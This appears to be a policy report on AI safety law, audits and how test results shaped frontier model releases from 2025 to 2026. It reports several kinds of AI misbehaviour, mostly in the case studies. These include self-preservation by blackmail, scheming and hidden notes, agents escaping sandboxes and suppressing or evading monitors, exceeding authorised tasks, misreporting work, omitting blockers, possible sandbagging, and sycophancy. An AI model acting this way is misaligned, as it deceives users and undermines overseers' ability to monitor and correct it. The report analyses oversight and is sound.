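An auditor could catch a developer that skipped tests it had promised to run. But a developer that promised only easy tests and ran them all might pass, because compliance with a framework does not show that the framework is good. The existing third-party review of Anthropic's procedures has the same limit. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release, so it is more likely to improve later release decisions than to prevent a bad one.

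In October 2026 California passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). NPR found only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Experts with no connection to the developers are hard to find, so a state that requires audits may have to choose between independent auditors and skilled ones.

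### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary. It does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

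The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. Under the accord, an outside assessor checks whether controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", so a monitor designed to catch half of all sabotage attempts would pass if it caught half. The board committee receives the reports and must ensure that someone fixes the problems, but the accord does not mention delaying a release.

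In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. The deadlines make failure easier to see, but the accord sets no penalty for it.

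The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. If they agreed on common tests, six companies could adopt the same tool at once. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation and stronger internal risk management. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal act could either strengthen the current duties or replace them with weaker ones.

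### Testing agreements with governments

Government institutes in the US and the UK test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers such as OpenAI. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system in June 2026 under which the federal government can examine frontier models before public release.

These arrangements can lead to tests that the developer would not have run itself, particularly tests that draw on knowledge only a government has. The developer receives the results while it can still act on them. But participation is voluntary, so a developer can withhold a model from testing or release it despite a bad result.

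Private evaluators have even less bargaining power. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, according to its disclosure, cited by NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that developers can "almost dictate terms", and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

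### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and development and endangered the public by building advanced models without adequate safeguards. International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

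Bonta calls the Hugging Face break-in "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an insecure environment with too little supervision (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety and obstructed his investigation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the major developers have found (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

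The state wants a court order requiring safe testing and development, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of about 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000. The court might count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation. For OpenAI, the order could matter much more than the fine, because a judge could tell the company how to run its tests.

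Liability can change how developers test AI systems while leaving them free to choose whichever tool reduces the risk most cheaply. Suppose a developer sees a 2 per cent chance that an agent will escape during a test and cost the company $300 million in damages. A better-isolated test environment that costs $2 million and halves that chance would save an expected $3 million, so it is worth buying. If the likely damages were only $100 million, it would save an expected $1 million, and the developer might not buy it.

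Test records can also become evidence against the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. In a separate suit over ChatGPT, Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored internal and external safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

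A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to test less or write less down, though that would be a risky way to avoid liability, since California also alleges that OpenAI monitored too little. Duties to assess and report catastrophic risks also make it harder to cut testing and records, but they don't cover every alignment test a researcher might want to run.

### Leverage for safety staff, or more paperwork

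Supporters of legal duties think these duties help the people inside a company who want more testing. A manager can shorten an optional test to meet a launch date, but will find it harder to skip one that the company promised in its published framework. The Daily Herald reports that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, compared the bill to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel.

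This leverage is strongest for tests that a framework already names. A researcher with a new white-box method can't cite SB 53 to demand engineers or computing time, unless the company has promised to use such methods. The legal minimum is also low, because each developer writes most of its own requirements.

However, legal duties may favour tests that are easy to document. A biology quiz produces a score that an auditor can check quickly. Anthropic's experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness depend on choices of steering vector, strength and scenario that take pages to explain. A team with time for only one of these has a reason to choose the quiz, even if executives would learn more from the experiments.

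So far there is little sign of this at Anthropic, which published white-box results for Claude Opus 4.6 and later models after SB 53 took effect. The duty to summarise results may even encourage companies to use such methods, since they can report the results in the system card they already have to publish.

The laws may do more harm by encouraging vague frameworks, because a company that can be sued for breaking a precise promise has a reason not to make one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both leave a lot to judgement, but the law is unlikely to be the main cause. Anthropic replaced several of its fixed rules in October 2024, almost a year before California enacted SB 53, and gave scientific reasons for doing so. A law could reduce the problem by setting a few minimum conditions, such as 20 business days for outside testing, and letting developers choose the methods.

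### Enforcement up to December 2026

Bonta's office began preparing for technical cases by November 2025, when he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His lawsuit a year later is the first by a state over the cyberattacks, Reuters reports, and several other attorneys general are investigating. Both of the lawsuit's reported claims rest on general law that long predates SB 53, so it provides little evidence of how well the new duties work.

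The investigation has already produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. California says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure is self-reported and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

New York's and Illinois' laws have not yet taken effect. From 2027, California must publish annual summaries of the incidents and employee reports that its officials have reviewed. The summaries will be anonymous and combine data from all developers, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company's tests missed them.

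## Releases that test results changed, and releases they did not

None of these laws requires a developer to withhold a model because of a particular test result, so developers mostly decide for themselves how to respond to bad results. For a handful of releases since April 2025, outsiders can compare the test results with what the company did next, but developers disclose much less about who made the decision.

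### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had run the update on standard sets of maths, coding and chat questions, and experienced model designers had talked to it at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small number of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. The company used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the problem for some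 time and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

OpenAI's update scored well, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they complained about its tone and style, not specifically about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its account doesn't name the people who overruled the testers, so outsiders can't tell how senior they were.

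The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy. The update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test also counted those ratings. If people enjoy flattery, training on their approval makes a model more flattering, and the model then scores better on a test that measures approval. The expert testers had a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

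A small trial can also miss rare harms. If the GPT-4o update encouraged a dangerous decision in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 20,000 conversations would contain about two such cases, which might go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week with the updated model, there would be about 50,000 cases a week.

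OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend after the launch and saw the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measurement or a tester's impression. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, so it promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

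These promises made alignment evaluations a formal part of the launch decision, but OpenAI did not set a score at which a model would fail. Outsiders had little evidence of whether OpenAI would keep the promises until September 2026, when it had to decide whether to launch GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early snapshot for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue an aim of its own. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing that version internally or externally.

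Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the snapshot had tried to write self-propagating worms, invented legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, but that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Axios quoted the list without that qualification. Apollo also judged that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming, and objected instead to how often it schemed.

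Anthropic replied in the system card, in a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, that its own staff had seen similar behaviour. It attributed most of the scheming, but not all, to a known fault that it had not yet dealt with when Apollo ran its tests. The snapshot was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), and most of Apollo's tests used such prompts.

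Anthropic never sold the snapshot that Apollo rejected, so it did not override Apollo's advice against external release. But Apollo's influence is uncertain, because Anthropic had found the problem itself and would probably have worked on it anyway. Apollo also advised against internal use, and the passages quoted from the card don't show whether staff stopped using the snapshot.

Apollo also did not confirm that the fix had worked. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought it strange that Anthropic had paid for this advice and then not hired Apollo to test the final model. The commenter considered other companies much worse for neither admitting such risks nor taking reasonable precautions. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own tests of the final version. In one of these tests, which used a fictional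 scenario, Opus 4 learned that a new system would replace it and repeatedly tried to blackmail an engineer, though it tried milder methods first.

### Warning levels and safeguards

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3 measures, meant mainly to stop people from using the model to make weapons. It called this step precautionary and provisional because it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The unclear capability result led Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards but not to withhold the model.

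OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year. It defines High capability in biology as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this, according to a copy of its web page kept by ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to such pages, but it applied the stricter rules anyway. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's early warning for Gemini 2.5 Pro had likewise led to earlier work on safeguards.

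In each case the company responded to the warning by adding safeguards instead of halting the release, which is how the frameworks were designed to work. The companies might have built some of these safeguards anyway, because they have commercial and legal reasons to prevent misuse. The warnings mainly affected how early the work began and how strict the safeguards had to be at launch.

Developers have also responded to strong hacking skills by restricting who can use them. Anthropic reserved the full cyber capability of its Mythos models, which began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, for participants in a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, from the analyst firm Futurum Group, compares this to OpenAI's handling of its own most dangerous model and says the same Mythos tier underpins Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic thus sells much of the model's ability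 while withholding the riskiest part. Google similarly offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which has looser limits on hacking requests, only to vetted defenders.

Anthropic most likely limited the release of Mythos Preview because of its capability results. The restriction alone doesn't prove this, since a restricted release can also help a developer that is short of computing power or wants to try a product with a few customers. White-box tests also found signs of concealment when the model took forbidden actions, but these are a less likely reason for the limits, because limiting the number of customers does more to prevent misuse by attackers than to prevent concealment by the model.

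### DeepSeek V3.2

Some developers publish no safety results that could have affected a release decision. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its technical report describes the model's design, training and benchmark scores but no pre-release safety tests.

DeepSeek may have run such tests without reporting them, so outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing worrying, found something and released the model anyway, or never looked. Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model like DeepSeek's, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day because every user's request went through its servers.

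### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI gathered stronger evidence of GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability between its August warning and the Critical rating on 1 September. When experts directed it at a hardened browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI reports that Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

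This result changed the release's timing, safeguards and access. Besides pausing some internal work and restricting the hacking features, OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. OpenAI accepted a commercial cost, since it warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date. The Hugging Face break-in may also explain part of the delay.

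On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed findings that the model's chain of thought had become less informative and that the model could sometimes evade monitoring. OpenAI did not mention any delay or access limit resulting from these findings.

OpenAI had arguments for releasing Astra. Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers asked it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid its reasoning in innocent-looking text. OpenAI thinks a model that doesn't hide its reasoning this way could probably evade monitors only on tasks that need little thought. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

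OpenAI's misalignment monitors gave some further protection. But they read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning was becoming less informative. If Astra is more likely to leave incriminating details out of its reasoning, some of the fall in flags could come from weaker detection instead of better behaviour.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that OpenAI's claims about hidden reasoning are unjustified and that some of the apparent improvements may be warning signs. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Astra never attacked a forbidden target. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, however, it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety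 concerns* reports. The two results may both be right, since a model can avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another.

OpenAI published two different honeypot figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, two days apart, for what appears to be the same test or a close variant. The first was 56 per cent, and the second, in *GPT-6 Astra*, was 48 per cent. The Astra model scored zero both times, so the difference hardly affects the comparison, but a rule with a limit of 50 per cent would have failed Sol on the first figure and passed it on the second.

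Much of the difference between OpenAI's two responses probably comes from its framework, which has a threshold for hacking skills but none for how easily people can monitor a model. A finding without a threshold can still influence executives, but it doesn't require anyone to change anything.

### The pause in September

OpenAI stopped much of its frontier work again less than three weeks after Astra went on sale. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access got round a network restriction and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. This was slower than the standard OpenAI had described for Astra in August, when it expected staff to pause an activity unless they could dismiss an alert within 30 minutes, though OpenAI may not have applied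 that standard to this research model.

OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It had AI agents try to escape from their test environments, and they succeeded. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could easily use without being detected by its monitors.

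This time, tests affected the conditions for restarting, but a live alert had caused the pause. As in August, OpenAI resumed the work under stricter controls. It announced the restart only on 23 October, 22 days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, so the exercise also helped other software users.

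### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

During this pause, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on 28 September that the model had not met its standards. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

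Some of this came with an improvement customers would want. The model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Suppose an agent can't finish a report because it lacks permission to open a folder. A lazy model gives up, an overly persistent one opens the folder anyway, and a well-behaved one asks the user. Training that rewards finished reports can push a model from giving up to opening the folder without permission.

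Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. She did not say who made the decision, and OpenAI did not say what score the model would have needed. This suggests that people weighed the results rather than applying a fixed rule. Still, OpenAI blocked the launch over deception and reliability, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

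Other things made the decision easier. The pause had left many of the company's most capable models idle and might have delayed an October launch anyway. Sam Altman had just publicly supported a slower pace of development. According to the LessWrong critique, most of GPT-6.1's training could be done within a week. If so, OpenAI gave up much less than it would have by abandoning a model that took months to train. But OpenAI cited specific test results and gave up a planned product, so this remains the strongest public case of alignment evaluations stopping a release.

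OpenAI kept working on the underlying model and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to passages quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment evaluations, but was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

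Leaving out an obstacle resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Without scores for all three models on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was much more honest than GPT-6.1 or OpenAI accepted more dishonesty this time.

Other results clearly changed the safeguards. Tests showed that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. This is one of the most direct links between a test and a change in these cases, because OpenAI itself gives the test as the reason. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to customers after rating it High in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI tightened monitoring and containment in response.

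In outside biology tests, Sequitur Research found large improvements over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress. Thezvi suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the conflicting results. The conflict had little effect on the rating because OpenAI already treated the model as High. A result suggesting Critical capability would have mattered more.

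### The releases compared

| Release | What the results showed | Who knew and who decided | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores and user ratings; some testers uneasy | Staff deciding on the launch; no names given | Nothing before launch; OpenAI withdrew it within days | Users' reactions, not tests, led to the withdrawal |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Frequent scheming in an early snapshot; weapons threshold not ruled out | Apollo and Anthropic; Anthropic decided | The model and its safeguards | Anthropic had already found the scheming |
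| GPT-5, August 2025 | No definitive evidence of High biology capability | OpenAI | Stricter safeguards | OpenAI might have added some without the warning |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | None reported | Unknown | Nothing known | Unreported tests may exist |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking skills | Anthropic | Access | Limited computing power or a cautious product trial |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical hacking skills; less informative chain of thought | OpenAI, which told the public in August; no individuals named | Timing, safeguards and access, because of the hacking skills | The Hugging Face break-in |
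| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | OpenAI's safety staff; final decision maker not named | OpenAI cancelled the release | The training pause and pressure to slow down |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Weaker jailbreak resistance; more omitted obstacles | OpenAI | Refusals, monitoring and access | Some controls may have followed from the September escape |

Test results stopped one of these eight releases. In five others, the developer changed the model, its safeguards, its timing or who could use it, and then released it. The remaining two are the GPT-4o update, where the tests changed nothing before launch, and DeepSeek V3.2.

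The number of releases that test results stopped depends on what counts as a separate model. If GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of GPT-6.1, OpenAI delayed a release by several weeks but did not stop it. If the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 counts as a separate model, Anthropic held one back. Developers make many versions of a model, so almost any stopped release can later look like a delayed one.

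The kind of finding probably affects a release more than the number of findings. If criminals might misuse a capable model, the developer can filter their requests or limit access and still sell it to everyone else. Those measures help less when a model misleads its users or exceeds its instructions, because any customer may encounter that behaviour. The developer can then monitor the model, retrain it or accept the risk. Capability results for GPT-5, Mythos Preview and Astra led to safeguards or access limits. Anthropic did more work on Opus 4 after finding serious scheming, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-6.1 after finding deception. OpenAI released Astra and GPT-6.2 despite milder or less certain alignment findings.

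### Models missing from the record

Eight well-documented releases can't show how often developers stop a model's release. Five of them are OpenAI's, and each is included because someone published what happened. A company that rejects a checkpoint after a bad test has no duty to announce it, and outsiders won't notice the cancelled release if the company never announced a launch.

Suppose a developer tests 40 models, releases 30 and stops 10, but only two of the stops become public. Outsiders would know of 32 models and conclude that the developer stopped about 6 per cent, when it stopped 25 per cent. The public record would therefore greatly understate how often test results stop a release.

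A company under criticism benefits from announcing that it held back a model for safety reasons, and it may give that explanation even when the product was simply late or disappointing. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 is more convincing than a general claim of caution because it names particular faults, but outsiders haven't seen the underlying results.

The public evidence may also omit some releases. An assessor could have given Google or OpenAI the same advice in spring 2025 about a model released without a system card, and the public would not have known. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in the Opus 4 system card, so similar findings about its earlier models would have been less likely to appear.

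Even when a developer discloses a model it hasn't released, it is hard to tell whether test results were the reason. The unreleased model in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report might have failed a test, been too expensive to sell, or not been ready. Developers could make such cases clearer by publishing each year how many models they considered for release, how many they held back, and whether a test result was the main reason.
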